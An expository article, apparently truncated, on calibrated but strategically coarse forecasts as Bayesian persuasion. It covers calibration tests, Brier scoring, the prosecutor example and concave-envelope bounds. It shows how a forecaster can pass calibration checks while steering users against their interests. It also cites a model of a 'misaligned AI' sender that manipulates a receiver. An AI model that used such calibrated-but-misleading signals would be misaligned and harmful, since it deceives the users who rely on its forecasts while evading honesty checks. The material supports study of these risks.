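# Calibrated but strategically coarse forecasts as Bayesian persuasion

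## What do calibration, sharpness and persuasion mean here?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. People who cannot judge the event for themselves act on the forecast, and a common way to decide whether a forecaster deserves their trust is to compare its past forecasts with what happened. Statisticians call forecasts that pass this test calibrated. Economists use the term Bayesian persuasion for the study of how someone with information can change another person's decision just by choosing how much of it to release. Both subjects apply to a forecaster that knows more than it announces and has a stake in what its users do.

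### Calibration

Take a forecaster that announces a probability of rain every day. Write Y = 1 for a day on which it rains and Y = 0 for a dry one. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every number q that it uses,

q = E[Y | forecast = q].

If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days given 80%, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses.

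An 80% chance of rain leaves a 20% chance of none, so one dry day does not refute the forecast. A single day can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, but a longer record can provide evidence against other forecasts. Suppose it rains on eight of the first ten days to which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. If 30% had been right each time, eight or more wet days in ten would occur about once in 600 tries, so the 30% is probably wrong.

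Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), turned this into a theorem. If a forecaster holds beliefs that obey the laws of probability, reports them honestly, and learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, it must be certain that its forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run. Dawid found the result awkward, because real forecasters do turn out miscalibrated and a consistent one has to rule that out in advance. If the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, however, its forecasts are guaranteed to match the frequencies in the long run. Pomatto points out in the lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability* that a calibration test therefore carries no risk of rejecting an expert who knows the true law of the process. But passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster knows that law. Pomatto also presents a 1998 result of Foster and Vohra, which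 shows that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass by randomising its forecasts in the right way.

Calibration is defined in the long run, but Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, objected that no finite record puts any constraint on a limit. A usable test therefore needs a tolerance. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) take the gap between each forecast probability and the observed frequency of the event when the forecaster gave that probability, weight the gap by how often the forecaster gave it, and add up the results. The forecaster passes if the total stays under a margin that shrinks as the record grows. If the margin shrinks too fast, honest forecasters fail. After one day, for example, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so even a correct forecast of 80% doesn't match it.

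They illustrate the test with ten days of weather in which each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. A forecaster that knows this can give an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. These are its true conditionals, the probabilities of rain given everything it knows about that day. The table compares them with a coarse version, an extreme version and a forecaster that says 50% every day.

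| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | rain | rain | rain | rain |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Coarse | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

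The constant forecast of 50% is calibrated because it rained on five of the ten days. The truthful forecasts are also calibrated, since it rained on four of the five days at 80% and one of the five at 20%. The coarse forecasts are calibrated too, with rain on three of the five days at 60% and two of the five at 40%, even though Jain and Perchet produced them by deliberately garbling the truthful ones. Only the extreme forecasts are miscalibrated, because one of the days at 100% was dry and one of the days at 0% was wet.

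So a forecaster can pass a calibration test by always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Dawid knew this and called calibration a minimal property, well short of what makes forecasts good. His theorem also suggests a harder test, because it covers any selection of days that someone makes before seeing their outcomes. One could select only the days that follow rain. It rained on four in five of those days (counting day 1, whose truthful forecast of 80% implies rain the day before), so the constant 50% forecast fails. But whoever runs this test must know the previous day's weather, and users cannot sort cases by information that only the forecaster has.

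### Sharpness and scoring rules

The constant, coarse and truthful forecasts differ in sharpness, which is how far forecasts spread from the base rate towards 0 and 1. For calibrated forecasts of a yes/no outcome, the natural measure is their variance, called resolution. It is 0 for the constant forecasts in the table, 0.01 for the coarse ones and 0.09 for the truthful ones.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that forecasters should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. The calibration condition is needed because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so forecasts near 0% or 100% are sharp even when they are wrong. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives a forecast of "climatology", the meteorologists' term for the base rate, as its example of a forecast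 with no sharpness.

A calibration check can reveal little about sharpness, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. They drew 10,000 numbers, each from a bell curve whose centre moved at random between draws. One forecaster saw the centre every time and announced the right curve. Another ignored it and announced the same wide curve every time. The standard calibration check is a histogram of where the outcomes fall within the announced distributions. It should be flat, and it was flat for both forecasters.

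Well before then, meteorologists wanted a single number that takes account of both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau were "playing the system" by announcing whatever the verification scheme would reward instead of what they believed. His remedy is now called the Brier score. In its modern form for yes/no events, it is the average of (q − Y)² over all forecasts, and lower is better.

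The algebra behind it is short. Suppose the forecaster's true conditional is p and it announces q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't control p(1 − p), but (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so announcing p is the one best policy. With a true conditional probability of 80%, saying 80% gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while saying 60% or 100% gives 0.20. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if the forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual belief. The Brier score is one of infinitely many such rules. Another is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review,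 reports that the public forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that its counterpart Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

On the ten days in the table, the truthful forecasts score 0.16, the coarse ones 0.24 and the constant 0.25. The extreme forecasts score 0.20, which beats the coarse and constant forecasts even though both of those are perfectly calibrated, because the Brier score rewards telling wet days from dry ones as well as penalizing miscalibration. Brier found the same benefit in ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten days, and the forecaster scored 0.19, where a constant 30% would have scored 0.42 (on his original scale, which runs up to 2). He added that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each number, as well as how closely the forecasts match the frequencies, and that the most useful forecasts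 tend to be those near 0 and 1.

Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster that cares only about its score does best by reporting its true beliefs. Jain and Perchet give the example of a financial analyst who also cares about an investor's decision, because she earns a commission when the investor buys a particular asset.

### Bayesian persuasion

Kamenica (2019) describes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an outcome easier for them to achieve, and giving them information. He calls the third "persuasion". It is "Bayesian" when the recipients understand how the information came about and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. This kind of persuasion can work even though it involves no lying or gullibility.

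The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and whom to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

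If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge still puts the chance of guilt at 30% and acquits everyone. If he investigates so thoroughly that guilt is always plain, she convicts only the guilty 30%. He can win more convictions with an investigation that is reliable only when it clears someone. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, chosen at random, and it clears the rest.

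Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. The investigation incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. Faced with an incriminating result, the judge computes

P(guilty | incriminated) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100 while knowing that 70 in 100 are innocent, and knowing too that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce exactly this. Each conviction is still a reasonable decision given what she has in front of her. What she gets out of it is nothing: 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence.

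The strategy depends on the judge having only two choices, to convict or to acquit. Clearing 40 defendants lowers her belief that they are guilty from 30% to zero, but the prosecutor loses no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway. Half of the remaining 60 are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them all. If he added one more innocent defendant to that group, only 30 in 61 would be guilty, and she would acquit them all.

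Persuasion also depends on commitment. The prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance and cannot hide or alter its results. If he could say "guilty" whatever the tests found, he would always say it, and a judge who knew that would ignore him and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment in this case by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also give examples in which someone already has all the information and commits to a rule for disclosing it, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy.

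The judge's belief ends at 0 for 40% of defendants and at 0.5 for 60%, so its average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of beliefs Bayes-plausible when its average equals the prior. Every investigation produces such a distribution, because a rational judge cannot expect evidence to move her belief, on average, in a known direction. Their first proposition adds the converse, that some investigation can produce any given Bayes-plausible distribution. Full disclosure (belief 1 for 30% of defendants, 0 for the rest) is Bayes-plausible, and so is revealing nothing (belief 0.3 for everyone). The condition also prevents the prosecutor from raising the judge's belief to 0.5 or higher for more than 60% of defendants. If a share s of defendants reach that level, they contribute at least 0.5s to the average, which must be 0.3, so s is at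 most 0.6.

Suppose the prosecutor announces probabilities of guilt instead of test results, giving 0% for the 40 defendants he clears and 50% for the other 60. Someone who later learned the truth about every defendant would find no guilty ones among the 40 and exactly 30 among the 60, so his forecasts are calibrated by the definition above. Bayes' rule fixes the average of the judge's beliefs, and calibration fixes how often the defendants given each probability are guilty, but the prosecutor still chose how to sort the defendants and doubled his convictions by doing so.

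## How can a calibrated forecast steer the person who reads it?

The judge knew exactly how the prosecutor had designed the investigation. A forecaster can get the same kind of result even when the reader knows nothing about its methods and only checks its forecasts against what happened.

### Strong and weak proposals

A user receives a long series of investment proposals. Each one succeeds (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). If he acts on a proposal by putting money into it, he gains 2 when it succeeds and loses 3 when it fails. If he declines, he gets 0. When a proposal has probability p of success, acting is worth on average

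2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

This is zero at p = 0.6, so he acts at 0.6 and above. (At exactly 0.6 he is indifferent and, like the judge, he acts.)

Half of the proposals are strong, with a true conditional of 0.8, and half are weak, with a true conditional of 0.2. The user can't tell which are which, but a forecaster can, although it doesn't know which strong proposals will fail or which weak ones will succeed. The forecaster earns a commission whenever the user acts, whatever happens to his money. The user takes its forecasts at face value, acting as if each announced number were that particular proposal's probability of success.

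Without forecasts, the user would face a 50% chance each time. Acting would be worth −0.5, so he would never act. With truthful forecasts, he can act on the strong half of the proposals, gaining 1 on average each time, and decline the rest. He then gains an average of 0.5 per proposal, and the forecaster collects its commission on the half he accepts.

The forecaster can collect more by announcing 0.6 for every strong proposal and a random half of the weak ones, and 0.2 for the other weak ones. The table shows 100 proposals whose outcomes match the probabilities exactly.

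| Forecast | Strong proposals | Weak proposals | Successes | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 45/75 = 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 5/25 = 0.2 |

Both forecasts match their frequencies, so the forecaster is calibrated. The user now acts on 75 proposals in 100. His 45 successes gain him 90 and his 30 failures lose him 90, so he ends up no better off than if he had never read a forecast. The forecaster has coarsened the forecasts by giving the same number to cases with different true conditional probabilities.

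A strong proposal lies 0.2 above the user's threshold and a weak one lies 0.4 below it, so the group can include at most one weak proposal for every two strong ones. With a 26th weak proposal, 45.2 of the 76 would succeed on average, or 59.5%. If the forecaster announced 0.595, the user would decline all 76. If it kept announcing 0.6, a long enough record would show that its forecasts were too high.

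*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) solves this problem for any number of kinds of case. When the user has two actions and the forecaster always prefers one of them, the forecaster starts with the cases most likely to succeed and adds progressively weaker ones until the group's average probability of success falls to the user's threshold. It forecasts the threshold for every case in the group and reports the true probability for the rest. With the numbers above, the paper's formula puts exactly half of the weak proposals in the group.

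They also allow the forecaster to be slightly miscalibrated, as any test on a finite record must. If the gap between forecast and frequency can average up to 0.02 over all proposals, then by their formula the forecaster can give 60% of the weak proposals a forecast of 0.6, and the user acts on 80% of all proposals. At a tolerance of 0.1, the forecaster can announce 0.6 for every proposal.

### Why this is Bayesian persuasion

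The example has the same structure as the prosecutor's problem, and the match is exact. The argument needs four premises.

1. The user takes forecasts at face value, so his action depends only on the announced number.
2. The forecaster cares about the user's action and perhaps about the outcome, but about nothing else.
3. The user listens to a forecaster as long as it is calibrated, however it arrives at its numbers.
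4. The forecasts that a calibrated forecaster can give are exactly the beliefs that a Bayesian could reach from some signal about the true conditional.

If all four conditions hold, choosing the most profitable calibrated forecasts is the same problem as choosing the most profitable signal.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a situation that may or may not hold. Premise 2 allows a forecaster to care about the outcome, because calibration fixes how often the outcome occurs at each forecast. The forecaster's average payoff when it announces 0.6 therefore still depends only on the number 0.6. Premise 4 is a mathematical claim that needs a proof in both directions.

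A signal is any way of sorting cases into groups by what the forecaster knows, with or without some randomness. A forecaster who announces each group's success rate as the forecast for every case in it is calibrated, because each forecast equals the success rate among the cases that receive it. This holds even if two groups have the same rate and so share a forecast, since the rate across both groups is still that number. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) states the same identity for any unknown quantity ω, E[ω | x] = x, where x is a Bayesian's expected value of ω after seeing the signal. For a yes/no outcome, that expected value is the probability of success.

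A calibrated forecaster's forecasts are themselves a signal, because they sort the cases into groups, one for each number the forecaster uses. A Bayesian who knew the forecaster's whole method and then saw "0.6" would work out the success rate among the cases that get a 0.6. Because the forecaster is calibrated, that rate is 0.6. Feng and Tang prove their version of the result by treating each forecast as a signal and its value as the belief that the signal produces.

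The user would therefore lose money even if he weren't credulous. If he knew everything about the method, he still couldn't tell which of the 75 proposals are weak, so he would still put the chance at 0.6 and have no reason to decline. He would do better only if he knew something about the individual proposals himself.

The judge in the courtroom example had to know the prior and the design of the investigation, and she had to apply Bayes' rule. Feng and Tang point out that a user of calibrated forecasts doesn't have to do any of this. They also describe calibration as a weaker kind of commitment, since the forecaster doesn't have to bind itself to one method in advance. The forecaster would still prefer to say "0.6" about every weak proposal, but Jain and Perchet show in a repeated game that the prospect of a bad record can be enough to stop it.

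The match also depends on how one defines the "state", the unknown fact that the sender's signal is about. In the prosecutor's case, the state was guilt. Here it is the true conditional probability of success, 0.8 or 0.2, rather than success itself, because the forecaster can't tell which members of the strong group will succeed. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this, noting that one can define the state as the result of the most informative signal the sender could produce. The sender then chooses how much to garble that result.

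### Which forecasts can a calibrated forecaster give?

If every calibrated forecaster pools cases in some way, we can describe all the forecasts it could make by describing all the ways to pool. A distribution formed by pooling parts of another distribution's mass at their averages is called a mean-preserving contraction.

Write λᵢ for the share of cases whose true conditional is pᵢ, and νⱼ for the share of cases that receive the forecast fⱼ. Let Gᵢⱼ be the fraction of the cases at pᵢ to which the forecaster gives fⱼ. In the definition that Jain and Perchet use, the forecasts are a simple mean-preserving contraction of the true conditionals if

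Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼ = νⱼ and Σᵢ λᵢpᵢGᵢⱼ = νⱼfⱼ for every j.

(The general definition also includes limits of sequences of such steps.) The left-hand equation is for cases and the right-hand one is for successes. Dividing successes by cases gives the success rate at each forecast, so together the equations require only that every forecast equal its own success rate. In the example, all of the strong half and half of the weak half receive a forecast of 0.6. The cases add up to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the successes to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is 0.75 × 0.6.

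Economists knew this description of possible beliefs before anyone applied it to calibration. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, derived such a description from older work on risk and on comparing experiments, and *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) credits the result about contractions to a 2014 paper by Kolotilin. Jain and Perchet prove the counterpart for long forecasting records. If the process behind the outcomes has stable long-run frequencies, a calibrated forecaster's forecasts must settle into contractions of the true conditionals, and the forecaster can produce any contraction that uses finitely many numbers.

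A calibrated forecaster's forecasts must average to the base rate, but not every distribution that does so (a Bayes-plausible distribution) is available to it. Pooling can only move forecasts inwards, so in the example none can lie below 0.2 or above 0.8. Forecasts of 0 for half of the proposals and 1 for the other half would average to the base rate of 0.5, but the forecaster doesn't know enough to give them and stay calibrated.

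When the only true conditionals are 0.2 and 0.8, and they are equally common, calibrated forecasts can take any values that stay between the two and average to 0.5. With three true conditionals, those two conditions aren't enough. If a third of the proposals have a true conditional of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, announcing 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half meets both conditions. But a group can have a success rate of 0.8 only if every case in it has a true conditional of 0.8, and only a third of the cases do. Pooling cases also can never increase variance, and the proposed forecasts have a variance of 0.09, while the true conditionals have a variance of 0.06.

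A small enough variance isn't sufficient either. If the forecaster announced 0.8 for 35% of the cases and about 0.34 for the rest, the average would be right and the variance would be only about 0.05, but the forecasts would still need more cases at 0.8 than there are.

The difference can change how often the forecaster gets the user to act. Suppose the user in this three-way case acts only at 0.7 or above. If the forecasts only had to have the right average, the forecaster could announce 0.7 for 60% of the proposals and 0.2 for 40%. But only a third of the proposals have a true conditional of 0.2, so it can't give a calibrated 0.2 to 40% of them. The best it can do is merge every 0.8 case with half of the 0.5 cases and announce 0.7 for them all, which gets the user to act on 50% of the proposals.

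This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's proposition that a sender can produce any Bayes-plausible distribution of beliefs. Their proposition concerns complete beliefs about the state, which here would mean a probability for each of the three kinds of proposal. A forecast gives only the average of such a belief, and different beliefs can have the same average. They warn about this with an example in which the state is −1, 0 or 1 and the sender's payoff is the square of the receiver's expected state. If the state has any chance of being 0, the sender must earn less than 1, even though someone looking only at averages would think the sender could earn 1 by making the receiver certain of −1 or of 1.

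### Where the 75% comes from

The example didn't prove that 75% is the most the forecaster can get. The proof uses a construction called the concave envelope, which also shows when coarsening helps the forecaster.

Plot the forecaster's payoff v(q) against the forecast q, for q between 0.2 and 0.8. It is 0 below 0.6, where the user declines, and 1 from 0.6 upwards, where he acts. Now stretch a string over the top of the plot from one end to the other. It rises in a straight line from 0 at q = 0.2 to 1 at q = 0.6, and then it runs flat. This is the concave envelope V, the lowest curve that never dips below v and never bends upwards. On its rising part,

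V(q) = (q − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), so V(0.5) = 0.75.

Calibrated forecasts must average to 0.5, the base rate. For any such forecasts,

average of v(q) ≤ average of V(q) ≤ V(0.5) = 0.75.

The left-hand inequality holds because V is never below v. The right-hand inequality holds because V never bends upwards, so its average height over several points can't exceed its height at their average. So no calibrated forecaster can get the user to act more than 75% of the time.

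The string also shows how to reach the limit. It touches the plot at 0.2 and 0.6, the two ends of the straight stretch that passes over 0.5, so those are the forecasts to use. The forecaster must give 0.2 a quarter of the time and 0.6 three quarters of the time, because 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) gives the general rule that when a state has two possible values, some best signal produces at most two different beliefs.

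With three or more true conditionals, the envelope gives only an upper limit. In the three-way case it gives 60% for the user who acts at 0.7, but the forecaster can reach only 50%. Jain and Perchet state that the envelope is exact when the true conditionals are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies on the line (or plane, and so on) through the others. Probabilities of a yes/no outcome all lie on one line, so two different conditionals always satisfy this and three never do. The envelope can still be exact for some users when the condition fails. For a user who acts at 0.6, the forecaster in the three-way case can reach the full 75%.

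If the forecaster instead knows the outcome of every proposal in advance, its true conditionals are 0 for half the proposals and 1 for the other half. This is the prosecutor's problem with different numbers. The string now starts from 0 at q = 0, and its height at 0.5 is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Out of 300 proposals, the forecaster announces 0.6 for all 150 that will succeed and for 100 that will fail, and it announces 0 for the other 50.

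Better information helps the forecaster here by letting it assign lower forecasts to the proposals it gives up on. Every forecast below the average allows more forecasts above it, and a forecast of 0 allows more than a forecast of 0.2. A forecaster that knew only the base rate would have to forecast 0.5 every time, and the user would never act.

The user gains nothing from the forecaster's better information. If this forecaster told the truth, the user would act only on proposals that were going to succeed and would make 1 per proposal, twice what he would make from truthful forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2. With the coarse forecasts, he gets 0 in both cases. He won't always get 0. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) derives bounds on a receiver's payoff when the sender uses its best signal.

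### When coarsening does not pay

Whether the forecaster has a reason to coarsen depends on how its payoff varies with the reader's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the payoff is convex in that belief, meaning its curve never bends downwards, the forecaster can do no better than to reveal everything. Giving two cases the same forecast replaces two beliefs with their average, and on a convex curve the payoff at the average belief is never higher than the average of the two payoffs.

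A forecaster that shares the user's interests has a convex payoff. At a forecast of q, the user gets 0 if he declines and 5q − 3 if he acts, and he picks the better of the two, so the payoff is flat up to q = 0.6 and then rises. A straight line from 0 at q = 0.2 to 1 at q = 0.8 has a height of 0.5 at q = 0.5, which is what truthful forecasts earn him per proposal.

A forecaster that cares only about its Brier score is in the same position, since merging different cases always makes that score worse.

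Real forecasters may care about both the commission and the client. Suppose this one earns 1 each time the user acts and also values the user's payoff at a fraction w of its own. Giving one more weak proposal a forecast of "0.6" earns a commission of 1 and lowers the user's payoff by 2 on average, so the forecaster gains by coarsening if w is below one half. Above one half, it does best by telling the truth, so the share of weak proposals given "0.6" drops abruptly from half to none as w passes one half. Partly shared interests can therefore be enough to make the forecaster fully truthful.

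Coarsening also gains the forecaster nothing when the user invests in proportion to the forecast and the commission is proportional to the amount invested. The total commission then depends only on the average forecast, which calibration fixes at 0.5, so every calibrated forecaster earns the same. The forecaster in the main example profits because the user's response jumps at 0.6. A forecast just below 0.6 earns it no more than a forecast of 0.2, and a forecast of 0.8 earns it no more than a forecast of 0.6.

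The forecaster sometimes also does best by revealing nothing. If three quarters of the proposals were strong, the base rate would be 0.65 and the user would act without any advice. Telling him which proposals were weak could only hurt the forecaster, and it could announce 0.65 every time and stay calibrated. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* states that, in general, revealing nothing is optimal exactly when the payoff at the base rate already lies on its envelope.

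A forecaster can have motives other than steering the reader toward one action. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state, where the true probability is 5% on half the days and 95% on the other half. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer, because users keep looking for information until they are sure. For some weightings of these two aims, the optimal calibrated forecasts for the platform are 15% and 85%. It announces 15% on eight-ninths of the 5% days and one-ninth of the 95% days, and 85% on the rest.

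### Is it a lie to say "0.6"?

On one in nine of the days when the platform is 95% sure of a good market, it tells its users 15%. The forecaster in the main example says "0.6" about weak proposals that it believes have a 20% chance. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, even though most people would call these forecasts lies.

Whether the forecast is false depends on what the number means. If "0.6" means "given everything I know, this proposal has a 60% chance of success", then it is false for every proposal in the series, including the strong ones, which the forecaster believes have an 80% chance. A user who takes forecasts at face value relies on this meaning, because he has to decide about the proposal in front of him.

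If "0.6" means "60% of the proposals I give this number succeed", then it is true, and the forecaster's record confirms it. A calibration check can confirm only this claim about frequencies, so a forecaster can be calibrated without being honest about its beliefs.

Economic models of communication differ on the same point. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast the work of Grossman and Milgrom, in which the sender must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth, with a model by Kartik that penalizes messages far from the truth. As a claim about frequencies, "0.6" satisfies Grossman and Milgrom's rule because it correctly places the proposal in a group that succeeds 60% of the time, though it leaves out that the forecaster knows more. As a report of belief, it is off by 0.4 for a weak proposal and 0.2 for a strong one, so Kartik's model would penalize it. Penalizing only miscalibration wouldn't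 discourage this forecast. Jain and Perchet describe a model by Guo and Shmaya that penalizes any gap between a forecast and the true probability of the outcome among the cases that receive it, and here that gap is zero.

The forecaster could also avoid the false statement and keep the commission by recommending actions instead of reporting probabilities. It would recommend acting on the same 75 proposals and declining the other 25, and the user would still make nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a sender can achieve with some signal, it can also achieve with recommendations that the receiver always follows.

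The forecaster could even keep saying "0.6" and believe it. If an assistant sorts the proposals into the same two groups and tells the forecaster only which group each one is in, the forecaster will believe 0.6 about each of the 75, and reporting that number is both honest and calibrated. This is close to the prosecutor's position, since he learned no more from his investigation than the judge did. A rule that forecasters must say what they believe would stop a forecaster that examines each proposal itself, but not one that leaves the sorting to an assistant.

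## How much can a user lose by taking such forecasts at face value?

The user in the main example would make 0.5 per proposal from truthful forecasts but makes 0 from the coarse ones. He can't do worse than 0 as long as the forecasts are exactly calibrated and he knows nothing about the proposals himself. If either condition fails, he can lose more.

### The floor

Let u(a, 1) be what an action a pays the user when the outcome occurs, and u(a, 0) what it pays when the outcome doesn't occur. If the outcome has probability q, the action is worth on average

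U(a, q) = q·u(a, 1) + (1 − q)·u(a, 0).

A user who takes a forecast of q at face value picks the action with the highest U(a, q). Because the forecaster is calibrated, the outcome occurs in a fraction q of the cases that receive this forecast, so U(a, q) is also the average payoff that action a would have earned in those cases. The user's choice therefore earned at least as much over those cases as any other action would have. The same is true for every other forecast, and therefore for the whole record.

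No fixed action beats following calibrated forecasts. Without forecasts, a user would take the fixed action that is best at the base rate, so following them leaves him at least as well off as relying on the prior alone.

The same argument applies if the user looks back over his record and considers replacing his actions by a rule such as "decline every time I invested". His swap regret is the most that any such rule could have added to his average payoff. With exact calibration it is zero, because each rule only changes what he does at certain forecasts, and he already took the best action at every forecast.

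According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user who relies on them alone has any swap regret, whatever his decision problem. To see why miscalibration always hurts some user, imagine one who must name a number and whose loss is the Brier penalty on it. If he names q in cases where the outcome occurs with frequency r, naming r instead would reduce his average loss by (q − r)² per case.

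The user in the main example gets only the guaranteed minimum, which is what he would get by acting on the base rate alone. The same is true of any user with two actions whose forecaster always prefers the same one. Either the base rate alone would have led him to take that action anyway, or the forecaster leaves him indifferent between the two actions whenever he takes it, so he gains nothing by doing so.

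A user can lose at most the full value of the forecaster's information, compared with learning everything the forecaster knows. For a yes/no outcome with base rate p, that value is at most half the gap between his highest and lowest possible payoffs. Suppose payoffs are measured from the lowest one, and let m₁ and m₀ be the best he can get when the outcome occurs and when it doesn't. With perfect information, he would expect p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. With no information, he can still expect at least the larger of these two terms by always choosing the best action for that outcome, so he loses at most the smaller term. Neither m₁ nor m₀ exceeds the gap, and p and 1 − p can't both exceed one half, so the smaller term is at most half the gap.

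A user who earns 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss can lose an average of 0.5 per toss. If the forecaster knows the result but wants him to guess heads, it can say 50% every time, and he earns 0.5 on average instead of the 1 he would earn if it reported the result.

### More than two choices

A forecaster sometimes has to leave the user with some gain. Suppose the user in the main example has a third option, a large stake that gains him 5 on success, costs him 10 on failure, and earns the forecaster a double commission. He prefers it to the small stake when the forecast is above 0.7, and at exactly 0.7 he is indifferent and takes the large one. The forecaster does best by announcing 0.7 for all the strong proposals and a fifth of the weak ones, and 0.2 for the rest. The user then takes the large stake on 60% of the proposals and makes an average of 0.5 on each, or 0.3 per proposal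 overall. With truthful forecasts he would make 1 per proposal. He still gains because the forecaster must announce at least 0.7 to get him to take the large stake, and at 0.7 investing is already better for him than not investing.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Eric Yachbes and Eva Tardos put a limit on how much a receiver can keep. In their model, the unknown state is a string of n yes/no facts, or bits. The receiver guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess. The sender, which they describe as a misaligned AI, sees the whole string and earns 1 for each bit the receiver guesses is 1, whether or not the guess is correct. The sender commits to a signal in advance, and the receiver knows how the signal works.

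Write R₀ for the receiver's average score from the prior alone. With full information he would score n. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the sender uses a signal that is optimal for itself, the receiver scores at most

(n + R₀)/2,

so he gets at most half of what full information would add. R₀ is at least n/2, since the likelier value of each bit is right at least half the time, and his score can therefore never exceed 3/2 of R₀. This is a ceiling on what he gains, and he may gain nothing.

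The proof starts from a limit on the two scores combined. On a bit whose true value is x, the receiver gets a point if the guess is correct and the sender gets a point if the guess is 1, so their points add up to at most 1 + x. A higher guaranteed score for the sender therefore lowers the maximum the receiver can get.

The sender can also guarantee itself a fairly high score under any prior. It draws a second string at random from the prior and announces both strings without saying which is real. Each is then equally likely, so the receiver is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit has prior probability p of being 1, he guesses 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². The sender's best signal must do at least as well in total, so the receiver's score is at most the sum over all bits of

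1 + p − (2p − p²) = 1 − p + p².

For a bit with p of at most one half, the prior alone gives the user 1 − p, and full information would add p. The extra p² is at most half of what full information would add. For p above one half, the calculation is the same with p and 1 − p swapped.

If the bits are independent, the receiver gains nothing. The sender can treat each bit as a separate case, as the prosecutor did with each defendant, and leave the receiver indifferent whenever it persuades him to choose 1. If the bits are nearly independent, so that every string has at least 1 − η times its probability under independence, the receiver gains only a little, at most ηn.

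The receiver can score higher when the bits are correlated, because a single signal has to influence his guesses on all of them. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits and six possible strings. Five of the bits are 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 2/5, so guessing from the prior alone gets 5 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 bits right on average. If the bits were independent, the sender could induce an average of 5.8 guesses of 1. With the correlation, it can induce only 5, and the receiver's score rises to 3.9, which is 39/31 or about 1.26 times his score from the prior.

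One of the sender's signals in this example narrows the string down to 001000 or 010111, with equal chances. Each of the last five bits is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the receiver guesses 1 for all of them. But the first bit is 0 in both strings, so the signal necessarily reveals it, and the receiver is certain to guess it correctly instead of having the even chance he had under the prior.

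The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open. They also assume that the sender sees the whole state, and leave the case of a sender with partial information for later work.

### A user with knowledge of his own

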